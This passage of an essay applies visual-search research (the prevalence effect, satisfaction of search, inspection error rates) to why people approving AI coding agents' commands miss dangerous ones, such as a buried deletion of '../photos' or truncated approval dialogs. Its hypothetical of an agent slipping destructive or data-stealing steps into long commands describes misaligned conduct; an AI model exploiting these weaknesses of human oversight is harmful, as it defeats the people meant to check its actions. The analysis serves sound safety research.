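Experience doesn't reliably prevent these misses. More experienced radiologists reportedly noticed the mass and the lymph nodes no more often than the others. Experience did help police officers in a simulated traffic stop, but about 33% of experienced officers still failed to notice a gun on the dashboard, compared with 58% of trainees. Unlike a gorilla in a scan, a gun at a traffic stop is something people learn to expect on the job.

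### Looking for "anything harmful"

A radiologist who checks a scan for pneumonia should also report a broken rib or a tumour. Radiologists call these incidental findings, meaning they may matter but weren't the purpose of the examination. To study why people miss them, Wolfe and colleagues designed a laboratory task called mixed hybrid search. Each participant memorised six targets: three specific pictures, such as a particular rabbit, and three broad categories, such as furniture or masks. After passing a test on all six, participants searched displays of up to 16 objects for any of these targets. Half the displays in the first two experiments contained one. Each experiment had 12 participants, who were not chosen for medical expertise.

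| How common the categories were | Specific pictures missed | Category members missed |
|---|---|---|
| Half of targets, first experiment | 9% | 27% |
| Half of targets, second experiment | 9% | 23% |
| One in five targets | 5% | 37.5% |
| Four in five targets | 17% | 14% |
| One in five targets, with up to two in a display | 3.6% | 36.6% |

(The last row counts displays that held one target.)

Unlike the radiologists with the gorilla, these people knew what they were looking for, and still missed about a third of the rarer category members. Wolfe and colleagues suggest that people find the specific pictures quickly, learn from them how long a search should take, and so give up before finding the harder targets. The disadvantage disappeared when category members made up most of the targets, so vagueness alone can't explain the misses, and rarity clearly matters.

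An approver's task has the same two parts. They check whether a command does the specific thing they asked for, and they are supposed to notice anything harmful. "Anything harmful" is a much looser category than "furniture", since it includes deleting photographs, sending out passwords and running a stranger's code. Wauters's players showed a similar pattern. They stopped most familiar commands like `rm -rf /` but approved `npm run analyze` more often than not. The cause may be different, though, because `npm run analyze` is also harder to understand.

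Later experiments tried three remedies. The most obvious, reminding people of the categories, didn't work. Every tenth trial showed a display with a red box around one object, usually a category member, and participants had to say whether it was a target. They missed only 2% of the boxed targets, but still missed about 30% of category members when they had to search. Even with only one picture and one category to remember, they missed 26%. The main problem was therefore neither forgetting the categories nor not knowing what belonged in them, since participants easily recognised the same kinds of objects when a box marked where to look.

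Asking two separate questions didn't help either. Participants first said whether the display contained a specific target, and then whether it contained a member of a category. They missed 35% of category members. They took a little over two seconds to answer the first question but only about one second to answer the second, which suggests that they hardly searched again. Adding "Have you checked this for anything harmful?" under the command in a permission prompt may not help for the same reason, since people may simply click "yes" to that too.

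Only a full checklist clearly reduced the misses. When participants had to click "yes" or "no" for each of the six targets on every display, they missed about 18% of category members. Each display took about 8.5 seconds, compared with roughly three for the two questions. At that rate, someone who answers 100 permission prompts a day would spend about 14 minutes on them, and real commands would probably take longer to check than pictures.

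An approver's checklist would have to replace "anything harmful" with narrower questions, such as whether any path leads outside the project folder. That question would lead the approver straight to `../photos`. But nobody can write a question for every possible harm, and a long list would make people impatient. Wolfe and colleagues add that a good remedy should improve d′ rather than merely shift the criterion.

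### How reliable industrial inspectors are

Factory inspectors search for faults all day, with training and written standards, so their results give some idea of what a careful approver could achieve. *The Role of Visual Inspection in the 21st Century*, by See, Drury and colleagues, puts the error rate at 20% to 30% for most inspection tasks and reports that inspectors miss defects much more often than they reject good parts. Only very simple accept-or-reject tasks have error rates as low as one in 1,000.

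See, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, also tested inspectors of parts for US nuclear weapons. As See reports in *Visual Inspection Reliability for Precision Manufactured Parts*, 82 inspectors examined 140 parts for eight kinds of defect. They rejected 85% of the defective parts, slightly better than the industry average of 80%, but also 35% of the good ones. That gives

d′ = z(0.85) − z(0.35) = 1.04 + 0.39 ≈ 1.4

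The criterion c is about −0.3, so the inspectors leaned towards rejecting. The people in Yan's test leaned towards approving and refused only 5.9% of the actions their task required. If the inspectors had been equally reluctant to reject good parts, with the same ability to tell good parts from defective ones (a d′ of 1.4), they would have caught only about 44% of the defective ones. The inspection was hard, but a developer who refused safe commands as often as the inspectors rejected good parts, about a third of the time, would soon switch the prompts off.

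*Visual Inspection Reliability Study* (See, 2014) reported preliminary figures from the same project, in which accuracy ranged from about 10% for some types of defect to 90% for others. The inspectors were examining small foil tabs for flaws such as tears, creases and fingerprints. Some flaws were a matter of degree, such as folds, which were acceptable only if small. An approver has to make the same kind of distinction with `rm -rf`, which can be harmless or disastrous depending on the folder it deletes.

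Training helps but doesn't remove the problem. See and colleagues explain that inspectors who learn to recognise a particular defect catch it more often and raise fewer false alarms. Learning how a defect affects the part's function also reduces false alarms. For an approver, the equivalents would be learning what `..` means and what happens to a deleted folder. In aircraft inspection, novices searched better after watching where experts looked. But See's study design required inspectors with at least a year of regular experience, who then trained until they reached 90% accuracy. As a group, they still missed 15% of defective parts.

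The review of research since the 1950s that See summarises found that no defect is detected by every inspector and that how well the same person detects defects changes over time. It recommends searching for one defect at a time, which is consistent with the checklist's success in the laboratory.

See tested whether a second inspector could help by re-examining only the parts that the first one felt unsure about. This wasn't an effective or efficient way to improve overall accuracy. One likely reason is that a search error doesn't make the inspector feel unsure. An approver who never saw `../photos` has no reason for doubt either, so a rule such as "ask a colleague if in doubt" wouldn't catch that miss.

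### Where commands differ from images

Search errors should be much easier to avoid in a single command than in a medical scan, because a command is usually much shorter and people read it in order. A chest CT can have 300 slices, and the reader has to keep track of which regions they have covered. The build command has 125 characters, which an approver can cover in about four seconds if they take in eight characters per glance and make four glances a second. If they still make a search error, they have probably skimmed or stopped early. This reasoning doesn't apply to a long script or a list of a hundred changed files.

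A command's appearance gives little help in finding the danger. A nodule is usually lighter and rounder than the tissue around it, so its appearance can attract a trained eye, but `../photos` has the same colour and lettering as everything else on the line. An approver therefore has to work out what each part of the command means.

Recognising a danger takes knowledge, which the laboratory task did not test. Anyone can tell that a picture shows a hat, so participants who missed one had failed to attend to it properly. An approver who doesn't know what `..` means could study `../photos` for ten seconds and still not recognise the danger. Under the radiologists' rule, a look that long would count as a decision error, even though the approver never understood that there was a decision to make. To identify such cases, researchers would have to ask people what they thought the command did as well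 as track their eyes.

The facts that make a command dangerous may also lie outside it. Deleting `../photos` is harmless if the folder holds spare copies, but the command looks the same if it holds the only ones. In the `report.csv` example from Hossain and colleagues' test, a person likewise had to know what the agent had done earlier and what the user allowed. A radiologist may also need the patient's history to interpret a nodule, but the nodule is in the image.

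Sometimes the missing facts are close by. Wauters's players could have read the script behind `npm run analyze` just above the prompt. Highlighting the script might have helped players who never looked up, but not those who read it and didn't understand what it did.

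## Why are rare dangers missed more often?

People miss a larger share of targets when targets become rare, even if each one is as easy to see as before. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. This matters for per-action approval because nearly all of an agent's requests are harmless. People stopped most of the dangerous requests in Wauters's game and Yan's simulated day, but these were unusual because more than a third of the requests were harmful.

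### The first experiments

Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search displays somewhat like the X-ray images at an airport checkpoint. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when one display in 100 did. A control experiment ruled out the possibility that the extra misses came from having less practice at finding targets rather than from rarity itself.

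Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, repeated the test with some changes. Their 20 participants searched 1,400 displays of 3 to 18 grey, blurred objects such as toys, birds and fruit. They pressed one key if they saw a tool and another if they didn't. Ten of them had no chance to correct their answers, with these results:

| Displays with a tool | Tools missed | False alarms | d′ | Criterion c |
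|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 0.70% | 3.7 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 19% | 0.22% | 3.7 | 1.0 |
| 2% | 31% | 0.06% | 3.7 | 1.4 |

(The last two columns apply the usual formulas to the average rates.)

Misses tripled while d′ stayed the same, so people could tell tools from other objects as well as before but needed more evidence before answering "tool". The bottom row is less certain than it looks because its 0.06% represents only about six false alarms.

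Practice doesn't explain these misses either. Half of the participants had already seen 120 tools when they began the rare block, and the other half started with that block, but the order made no systematic difference. Warnings also failed to prevent the effect. Fleck and Mitroff announced before each set of 200 displays whether tools would be common or rare, and told people to resist answering "absent" automatically.

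Older research on rare signals used brief signals, which observers can miss if their attention lapses at the wrong moment. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with screening, where the image stays up until the searcher moves on. A permission prompt also stays up until the approver answers, so the approver has time to look but may not use it.

### Cancers in the clinic

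Students in a laboratory may not try very hard, so the effect needed a test on professionals doing their own work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 100 mammograms, half of which showed cancer, to the normal workload of a hospital's breast-screening service over nine months. This raised the share of scans with cancer only from about 0.3% to about 1%. None of the 14 radiologists reported recognising a planted case. Nine months after this phase ended, six of them read all 100 scans in a single session of about three hours, so half of the scans they saw in that session showed cancer.

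The radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the clinic and 12% of the same cancers in the later session. They wrongly flagged 20% of the healthy scans in the clinic and 27% in the session, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The 15 cancers they missed in the clinic were visible on the scans, since all six radiologists found seven of them in the session and at least one radiologist found each of the others.

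These rates give a criterion of about 0.2 in the clinic and −0.3 in the session, so the radiologists needed more evidence to flag a case when cancer was rare. Sensitivity was also lower in the clinic, at about 1.4 compared with 1.8 in the session, but with only 50 cancers that difference could be due to chance. The clinic's 30% miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19% to 44%.

The two settings differed in more than prevalence. Flagging a healthy woman's scan had no consequences in the session, but in the clinic it would have meant more tests and worry for a patient. That alone could make readers less willing to flag a doubtful scan. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result, because radiologists should try harder for apparently real patients than for a study. That is reasonable, but it doesn't account for the consequences of false alarms. It is hard to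 run an experiment that separates these consequences from prevalence, because clinicians would notice if a tenth of their patients suddenly had cancer, and few would read thousands of normal scans in a laboratory. Approvers face both influences anyway, since most requests are safe and every refusal interrupts the work.

### Items that almost never appear

Clinics and laboratories can't easily test targets much rarer than 1%. *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* (Mitroff and Biggs, 2013) analysed millions of searches from Airport Scanner, a smartphone game in which players search bags for illegal items. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, 30 of the 78 illegal items each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players found them in only 27% of cases. They found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time.

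The relation was close to logarithmic, so each tenfold drop in an item's frequency lowered the detection rate by about the same number of percentage points. Detection depended on how often the particular item appeared, not just on how often a bag held anything illegal. An approver who regularly sees and questions `rm` could therefore still miss a kind of danger that appears once a year.

The game wasn't a controlled test of rarity. Players had met the rarest items only a few times, if at all, so they may not have known what some of them looked like. The 27% probably reflects this inexperience as well as the effect of rarity. Approvers have both problems too, since someone who has never seen a command steal data through a package script hasn't practised recognising one.

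### A stricter criterion and a shorter search

Wolfe and Van Wert (2010) explained the prevalence effect with two separate changes (summarised in Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). People adopt a stricter criterion, and they lower their quitting threshold, the point at which a searcher who has found nothing stops looking. In the long build command, someone with a low quitting threshold stops reading at `npm test` and never reaches the deletion. Someone with a strict criterion reads `../photos`, finds it slightly odd and lets it through.

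Eye-movement data support the second change. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* (Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues, 2019) reports that people look at fewer objects in each display as targets become rarer. Response times are also consistent with this change. In Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, people answered an average of 231 milliseconds faster in the lead-up to a tool they missed than in the lead-up to one they found.

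The evidence for the first change, a stricter criterion, is stronger. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. Each compared a condition where targets appeared in 1% to 30% of displays with a condition where they appeared in about half. Rarity made the criterion stricter by 1.8 standard deviations on average (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), which is a very large effect for psychology. It had no reliable effect on d′. Radiologists and airport screeners didn't differ reliably from novices.

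The true average may be somewhat smaller. The biggest shifts came from small studies. This can happen when small studies with weak results go unpublished, but real differences between the tasks could produce the same pattern. Caruso and colleagues also had usable data for fewer than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that qualified. Most of the rare conditions had rates between 2% and 5%, so there is little research on rates below 1%, where dangerous agent requests may well fall.

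People may search less thoroughly even when d′ stays steady. Someone who checks fewer objects finds fewer targets but also has fewer chances to mistake a harmless object for one. This drop in both catches and false alarms can look like a stricter criterion in the formulas.

A rough calculation suggests that such a shift could nearly halve the share of overreach that approvers block. Yan's participants blocked 60% of it, with a d′ of about 1.8 and a criterion of about 0.7. If overreach became as rare as the rarest tools in Fleck and Mitroff's experiment, and the participants' criterion rose by 0.7, a little less than in that experiment, they would block about 31%.

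### The criterion that makes the fewest mistakes

When danger is rare, a stricter criterion for refusing requests can be reasonable, because a faintly suspicious request is still probably safe and refusing it is probably wrong. Signal detection theory gives the best criterion for an approver.

Suppose the evidence from safe and dangerous requests follows two bell curves of equal width, centred at −d′/2 and +d′/2. Let p be the prevalence of dangerous requests, M the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. With evidence x, refusing is the better choice when

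p × M × (height of the dangerous curve at x) > (1 − p) × F × (height of the safe curve at x)

Dividing the height of the dangerous curve by that of the safe curve gives e^(d′x). Solving for the x at which the two sides are equal gives the best criterion:

c = (1/d′) × ln[ ((1 − p)/p) × (F/M) ]

The catch rate is then Φ(d′/2 − c) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−d′/2 − c), where Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the bell curve back into a proportion.

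Take a d′ of 2, a prevalence of 1% and equal costs, so that the aim is simply to be right as often as possible. The logarithm of 99 is 4.6, which makes c 2.3 and the catch rate Φ(−1.3), or about 10%. Other values follow in the same way:

| Prevalence of danger | Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Best criterion c | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| 10% | 1 | 1.1 | 46% | 1.8% |
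| 1% | 1 | 2.3 | 10% | 0.05% |
| 0.1% | 1 | 3.5 | 0.7% | under 0.001% |
| 1% | 10 | 1.1 | 44% | 1.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0 | 84% | 16% |

If 1% of requests are dangerous and missing a dangerous one is as bad as refusing a safe one, an approver who makes as few mistakes as possible will still miss about nine of the ten dangerous requests in every 1,000. This approver will also refuse an average of about 0.5 safe requests, for 9.5 mistakes in all. Approving everything without reading leads to ten mistakes. The neutral criterion, which suits a prevalence of 50%, would miss fewer than two dangerous requests but refuse about 157 safe ones. An approver who wants to be right as often as possible will therefore approve almost everything and gain almost nothing from reading.

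Being right as often as possible is the wrong aim when a miss can destroy a shop's only product photographs. If a miss does 99 times as much harm as a false alarm, the extra harm exactly offsets the odds of 99 to 1 against danger, and the best catch rate returns to 84%. The approver then also refuses 16% of safe requests. Someone who tires of the interruptions will drift back towards the 10% catch rate.

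A d′ of 2 may be generous for text. *The Geometry of Suspicion* (2026) measured an average d′ of 1.62 in people judging whether emails were phishing. With that value, 1% prevalence and equal costs, the best strategy catches only about 2% of dangerous requests. With the 99-to-1 cost, it catches 79% but refuses 21% of safe requests. A d′ of 4 would allow an approver to catch 98% while refusing only 2% of safe requests. Rarity therefore does the most harm when danger is buried, meaning that dangerous requests are hard to tell from safe ones.

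The calculation describes an ideal approver, and real people don't follow it exactly. Between 50% and 2% prevalence, Fleck and Mitroff's participants moved their criterion about three quarters of the distance given by the formula. They also leaned towards "absent" at every prevalence, including 50%, where the formula gives a neutral criterion. The formula also leaves out reading time. An approver who takes that time into account will read less when danger is rare, which lowers the quitting threshold as well.

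### Did they really fail to see it?

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that people had seen many of the rare targets they missed. After hundreds of "absent" answers, people may press the usual key before they react to what they saw. To test this, Fleck and Mitroff let the other ten participants reverse an answer by pressing Escape during the next display. These participants missed 27% of the rare tools before corrections and 10% after. Nearly all corrections (94.4%) changed a miss to a correct answer. In this task, people had noticed more than half of the rare tools they first missed, but too late to stop their first answer.

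Fleck and Mitroff found that even when people could correct their errors, the miss rate rose from 4% when tools were common to 10% when they were rare. The difference was not statistically significant, and they concluded that prevalence has no influence on errors when people can correct them. But with only ten people in the group, a nonsignificant result is weak evidence for that conclusion.

The finding also depends on the task. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) gave the same chance to correct mistakes to people searching images of baggage, who still missed many of the rare targets. A weapon in a crowded bag is harder to recognise at a glance than a tool among toys, so people notice fewer of their misses in time to correct them. Fleck and Mitroff themselves thought hasty key presses were an unlikely cause of misses in radiology, because a reader typically spends 30 to 90 seconds on an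 X-ray, while their participants took less than three seconds per display.

Eye tracking gives a more direct answer. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had 32 students search for a T or an O among similar shapes, with each target in 10% of the displays. Without any remedy, the students missed 32% of the targets. In more than half of those misses, their eyes had never landed on the target, so they could not have found it and then pressed the wrong key.

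Both kinds of miss probably occur at permission prompts. A developer who has answered "yes" all morning may click it again and realise half a second later what the command was. By then Claude Code has started to run it. A pause of a few seconds before execution, with a cancel button, would be the equivalent of Fleck and Mitroff's Escape key. It would help this developer, but not one who never looked at `../photos`.

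Another challenge came from radiology, where Gur and colleagues (2003) varied prevalence in a laboratory and found no significant effect on how accurately readers detected disease. Evans and colleagues explain that Gur's group measured accuracy as the area under a curve that plots catches against false alarms at every possible criterion. Like d′, this area measures sensitivity and doesn't change when the criterion shifts. In a 2008 reanalysis of the data, Gur's group found that readers' confidence ratings did change with prevalence, in a way that fits such a shift. The null result therefore agrees with the rest of the evidence about sensitivity, but it doesn't show that readers at work, who have to choose one criterion, will miss the same share of rare cancers as of common ones.

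The newest rival explanation is that people get bored and their minds wander. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people search for a T among Ls, with a target in either 10% or 50% of displays. After a quarter of the displays, they reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. People whose minds had wandered missed more targets, and in most of the statistical comparisons, also knowing the prevalence did little to help predict who would miss.

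The title claims more than the data support. Dewis and colleagues didn't control whose mind wandered, and the models without prevalence did only slightly better than those with it. They conclude that prevalence probably has some direct effect too. When no target was present, mind wandering made people slower to answer but rarity made them faster, so mind wandering can't explain the faster answers, which are the main sign of a lower quitting threshold. Still, an approver who is already thinking about the next task may click "yes" for reasons that have little to do with either of Wolfe and Van Wert's thresholds.

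### Rare attacks in email

Checking emails for phishing is more like approving agent actions than screening baggage is, because people have to read a message and decide whether acting on it is safe. Sawyer and Hancock had 33 students each handle 300 emails. For some students 1% of the emails carried malware, and for others 5% or 20%. The rarer the attacks, the more likely each one was to succeed. According to the security company Kaspersky's account of the study, the relation was closer to logarithmic than linear, as it was in the airport game.

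The study is small. Each student in the 1% group saw three attacks, so if the groups were equal in size, that group's result is based on about 33 attacks. The study still suggests that the prevalence effect extends to text. But the participants were students in a simulation, so we can't use it to estimate how often people would miss attacks on their own files.

Sawyer and Hancock also pointed out that a filter that removes most attacks makes the remaining ones rarer, and so harder for people to catch. Suppose 1% of an agent's requests are dangerous and an automated reviewer first blocks 89% of those, the rate that Anthropic's reviewer achieved on planted commands. About one in 900 of the requests that reach the person is then dangerous. If d′ is 2 and misses and false alarms are equally bad, the formula for the best criterion gives the person a catch rate of under 1%, down from 10% without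 the filter. The filter and the person together still stop more dangerous requests than the person alone would, but an estimate based on how well people do without the filter will overstate the combined benefit.

### When rarity makes people more suspicious

Levari and colleagues (2018) found an effect that looks like the opposite of the prevalence effect and named it prevalence-induced concept change. When blue dots became rare, people began to call purple dots blue, and when unethical requests became rare, they began to judge harmless ones unethical. An approver affected this way would refuse more borderline requests as real dangers became rarer.

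Feedback explains much of the difference. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments by Lyu and colleagues (2021) in which people sorted items one at a time. People who were told after each answer whether it was right became stricter about what counted as the rare category, while those who got no feedback became looser. People who get feedback learn that "no" is nearly always right, but without it, a long run of "no" answers may make them wonder whether they are defining the category too narrowly.

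In visual search, leaving out feedback usually weakens the prevalence effect without reversing it. People watching road scenes for hazards showed the effect only when they received feedback, as did experts and novices looking for cancerous blood cells. Across the studies that Caruso and colleagues combined, feedback after every answer was associated with a larger shift in the criterion. Feedback isn't essential, though, because what people expect seems to matter more than how they come to expect it. Fleck and Mitroff gave no feedback, but they had told people that tools would be rare. Evans's radiologists knew that cancer is rare without getting feedback after each scan.

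The two effects also concern different steps of the decision. Someone judging a purple dot can already see it and only has to decide what to call it, while someone searching for a target has to find it first. The same approver could therefore become stricter about borderline commands they read and still miss a plainly harmful item in the middle of a long command.

Approvers probably get enough feedback to push them towards approving. After each approval the tests run, the build finishes and the work continues, so the approval looks right even when it was wrong. A refusal gets no such confirmation, because nobody sees what the command would have done. If feedback affects approvers as it affects people in laboratory studies, they will tend to become less ready to refuse. A security officer who reviews logged requests and never learns the outcome may become more ready to refuse.

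### What reduces the effect

Most attempts to reduce the prevalence effect have failed. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) tried seven changes, including forcing people to answer more slowly and having them search in pairs. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only one helped people detect more of the rare targets. That change added bursts of common targets, with feedback, to a long search in which targets were rare and people got no feedback. It also led to more false alarms.

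Becker and colleagues got a better result with a similar method. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. They then searched another 250, plus 50 extra displays with feedback, shown either in one burst or scattered among the others. Both versions improved detection on the ordinary displays, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. The time students spent on displays without a target rose from 2.8 seconds to about 3.0. In the eye-tracking experiment, scattering the extra displays raised the detection rate from 68.0% to 75.6%. A further experiment suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, rather than from the feedback alone.

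When students searched for both T and O but the test displays contained only one of them, they got no better at finding the other because, as eye tracking showed, they looked first at shapes that resembled the frequently tested letter. Similarly, a company that planted only commands like `rm -rf /` in its permission prompts might teach approvers to look for `rm` without helping them spot danger in `npm run analyze`. Becker's results suggest that planting a mixture of commands would help approvers spot each kind included, since detection still improved for a target that appeared in just 20% of the tests.

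Airports already test screeners on a large scale with a system called Threat Image Projection, which inserts pictures of guns or explosives into the X-ray images of real bags and tells screeners at once when they find a planted one. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard has to take more training. Becker and colleagues note that the system has been used mainly for training and monitoring, so it is less clear how much it helps screeners find real weapons. In breast screening, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (2016) found that planted test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan.

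Planting enough tests could also burden users. In Becker's first experiment, the scattered tests raised the share of displays with a target from 10% to 25%. If one agent request in 1,000 is dangerous, a company would have to add about nine planted requests per 1,000 real ones to bring the share of targets to 1%, and about 110 to bring it to 10%. At 10%, users would spend much of their attention on tests and might start to assume that any alarming command was another one.

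Changing the payoffs helps somewhat. Kunar and colleagues describe a study by Navalpakkam and colleagues in which paying people for correct answers and fining them for misses reduced the effect. Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023), in *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, found that people detected rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same. When reward and prevalence favoured different targets, prevalence had the stronger influence.

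In experiments, Kunar and colleagues tried to change how people felt about their misses. Sixty people without medical training searched 500 mammograms, 20 of which contained a cancer. After each block, a third of them read that most people miss 20% of cancers and that they were missing about 40%, whatever their real score. They then missed fewer cancers than people who received no feedback, but they raised more false alarms, and their ability to tell cancers from normal mammograms (d′) didn't improve. When another group received invented figures for both misses and false alarms, misses didn't fall and false alarms rose. Signing a pledge to do one's best helped in a search for letters but not in mammograms. Stressing the medical importance of the task did reduce missed cancers. A company could hardly give its users false scores, but it could truthfully tell them how careless approvals have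 harmed others.

Slowing people down has done little to reduce misses. Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) penalised very fast answers with "speeding tickets", but miss rates stayed relatively high. Fleck and Mitroff suggest that people may have waited before starting to search. An approver facing a greyed-out "yes" button could likewise spend the delay looking at something else. Researchers disagree about a later study of delays by Rich and colleagues (2008). Kunar and colleagues count it as a failure, but Caruso and colleagues cite it as evidence that a forced delay can reduce the shift in criterion.

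Teaching people what is safe aims to raise d′ instead. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* (2021) trained novices to recognise 14 categories of permitted items so they could search bags for anything else. This approach suits targets that vary too much to memorise, as harmful commands do. A developer who knows exactly which folders a build creates has a good chance of noticing that `photos` isn't one of them.

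All of these remedies come from experiments with letters, simple objects or X-ray images, and how well they would work on agent approvals is unknown. Anthropic used planted commands only to measure what people approved, but the same technique could test a remedy. One group of users would get occasional planted commands with feedback, a second group would get none, and both would later face a kind of dangerous command that neither had seen in the tests. Becker's results suggest that the first group might do no better than the second on those commands.

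## Why do people stop reading before they reach the danger?

People search less thoroughly when danger is rare, but they also leave parts of a request unread for other reasons. Attention truncation means ending or narrowing an inspection before examining all the material. At a permission prompt, the interface may hide part of the request, or the approver may stop partway through or read only what seems relevant. In each case, the approver can click "yes" without having read `../photos`.

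### Commands cut short on screen

Some products have shown only the beginning of a command. When the code editor Zed asked for approval, it used to show a command's first line and the number of remaining lines. Cárdenas, Leal and dino changed this in *agent: Fix terminal command truncation in confirmation dialogs* because the old dialog could hide dangerous commands such as `rm -rf`. They write that commands now always display in full, but in their code a command longer than three lines still shows only its first three until the user clicks to expand it.

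A Codex user reported a less visible fault on OpenAI's forum, in *Approval only showing start of command*. The user asked the agent to request permission for two harmless commands joined by `&&`. The approval box showed only the first, but both ran. OpenAI's automated support agent called this a known limitation. The same fault would shorten the long build command to `cd ~/work/shop` in the approval box. One report doesn't show how many people had this problem or for how long. However, a user of the code editor Cursor made a similar complaint about commands cut to a single line, in *Chat Sidebar- Agent suggest command*.

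Careful reading doesn't help if the approver can't tell that text is missing. Zed's users could at least see how many lines were hidden and refuse for that reason. Even a complete command, such as `npm run clean`, can be uninformative. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) attributes 31 of 290 problem reports partly to uninformative prompts.

### Reading only what seems relevant

*Perceptual errors in pediatric radiology* (Taylor, 2017) describes "visual isolation", in which a radiologist examines the main area of an image and gives the edges little or no attention. One example is an X-ray taken to check a two-week-old baby's feeding tube. The tube was in the right place, but the radiologist missed a fractured arm at the edge of the image.

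Knowing why someone ordered an image usually helps radiologists read it. In a study that Taylor cites, the patient's history raised experienced radiologists' accuracy on chest X-rays from 38% to 84%. A misleading history can lower accuracy by directing the search to the wrong place. The short description in a permission prompt may likewise lead approvers to check only the part of the command it mentions.

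### Satisfaction of search

In the 1960s, radiologists described how a reader who finds one abnormality in an image becomes more likely to miss another. Tuddenham called this "satisfaction of search" because he theorized that the first find satisfied the reader, who then stopped looking. Many psychologists now call it a "subsequent search miss" because that name doesn't imply a cause.

Berbaum, Franken and colleagues were the first to test the effect in a laboratory, in *Satisfaction of Search in Diagnostic Radiology* (1990). They added artificial nodules to X-ray images that already showed other abnormalities. Readers detected the original abnormalities less accurately when a nodule was present, even though the nodule didn't cover them and nothing else in the image had changed.

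Comparing detection rates for first and later findings can overstate the effect, because people tend to find the easiest thing first. Taylor cites a study by Ashman and colleagues in which radiologists reading bone X-rays with several findings detected about 78% of first findings but only about 40% of second and third ones. The later findings were probably harder to see anyway. A fair comparison would measure how often people detect the same finding with and without another one present.

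*Satisfaction of search* (Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison with a task called "ghosts in the forest". Sixty people without radiology training looked for semi-transparent faces in photographs of dense forest, each with up to two faces. They clicked on each face they found and decided for themselves when to stop. They found 58.3% of the faint faces that appeared alone, but 48.1% of the same faces when the scene also had an obvious one. Eighteen radiologists did the same task at a conference and found 68.5% of the faint faces when they appeared alone and 50.0% when there was also an obvious one. With so few radiologists, their larger drop is not good evidence that training makes the problem worse.

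These figures count every scene with two faces, whichever face the person found first. Researchers who want to know what happens after a first find have to leave out the scenes in which someone found the faint face first. Those tend to be the scenes with the easier faint faces, so the remaining ones look worse even if the first find has no effect. Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) worked out the rate to expect in that case. If P is the share of faint faces that people find when they appear alone, and f is the share of double finds in which the obvious face came first,

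expected rate = (P × f) / (P × f + 1 − P)

With P at 0.58 and f at 0.88, this gives about 55%. Hollingworth's participants found 46% of the faint faces after finding an obvious one. Finding the obvious face therefore lowered their detection rate for faint faces by about nine percentage points, rather than the twelve that a simple comparison with 58% would suggest.

### Do people stop looking?

For a long time, the evidence seemed to contradict the original explanation, that people stop searching too early. In *Time Course of Satisfaction of Search*, Berbaum, Franken and colleagues (1991) timed ten observers and found that they spent the same time, about 46 seconds on average, on chest X-rays with no, one or two abnormalities. Both *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* and Wolfe and colleagues treat the explanation as refuted.

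Total time can be misleading, though, because a reader who finds something also spends time examining and reporting it. If the total stays the same, less time remains for everything else. Hollingworth and colleagues point to a 2013 study of chest CT scans in which readers spent nine seconds longer on the slices with an added nodule and twelve seconds less on the other slices.

In the forest task, Hollingworth's group excluded the time people spent reporting a face from their search times. People searched for 12.8 seconds when they found the obvious face but missed the faint one, and for 16.5 seconds when they missed a faint face that was alone. Those who usually kept looking longer after a first find also found more of the faint faces (a correlation of 0.54). This is good evidence that stopping early contributes to the misses, at least when targets are well camouflaged and time is limited.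 The correlation is weaker evidence than the timings, because people who search longer may also be more careful in other ways.

Stopping early can't explain every miss. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* reports a study of chest X-rays in which readers had looked at about 90% of the abnormalities they missed. In simple laboratory displays, people had looked at about half of the targets they missed. One of the review's two other explanations is that finding one target makes people more attuned to similar ones. In a simulated baggage search with nearly 100 possible targets, people were less likely to miss a second target if it resembled the first, such as another pistol. But they still missed some that were identical to the first, so this can't be the whole cause.

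The other explanation is that finding the first target uses up attention and working memory, the small store that holds what a person is currently thinking about. When Cain and Mitroff made the first target disappear as soon as people found it, people missed fewer second targets. *Self-Induced Attentional Blink* links some misses to a brief lapse known from other tasks, in which people tend to miss a target that appears 200 to 500 milliseconds after another.

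*Satisfaction of Search in Chest Radiography 2015*, the most recent chest X-ray study by Berbaum, Krupinski and colleagues (2015), found a different result again. Twenty radiologists read 64 images with and without an added nodule. The nodule didn't reduce their accuracy or reading time, but it made them more reluctant to report anything else. In signal detection terms, sensitivity (d′) stayed the same and the criterion became stricter. Berbaum and colleagues don't know why their result changed after two decades. All these causes may well contribute, in proportions that depend on the task.

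### An obvious fault and a hidden one

Suppose the shop's project rules require `npm ci`, but the agent has written `npm install` in the long build command. The developer spots this at once and refuses the request with a note. The agent corrects that part and asks again, and the developer checks the correction and approves. Both requests also included deleting the photo folder, but the developer objected only to the minor fault.

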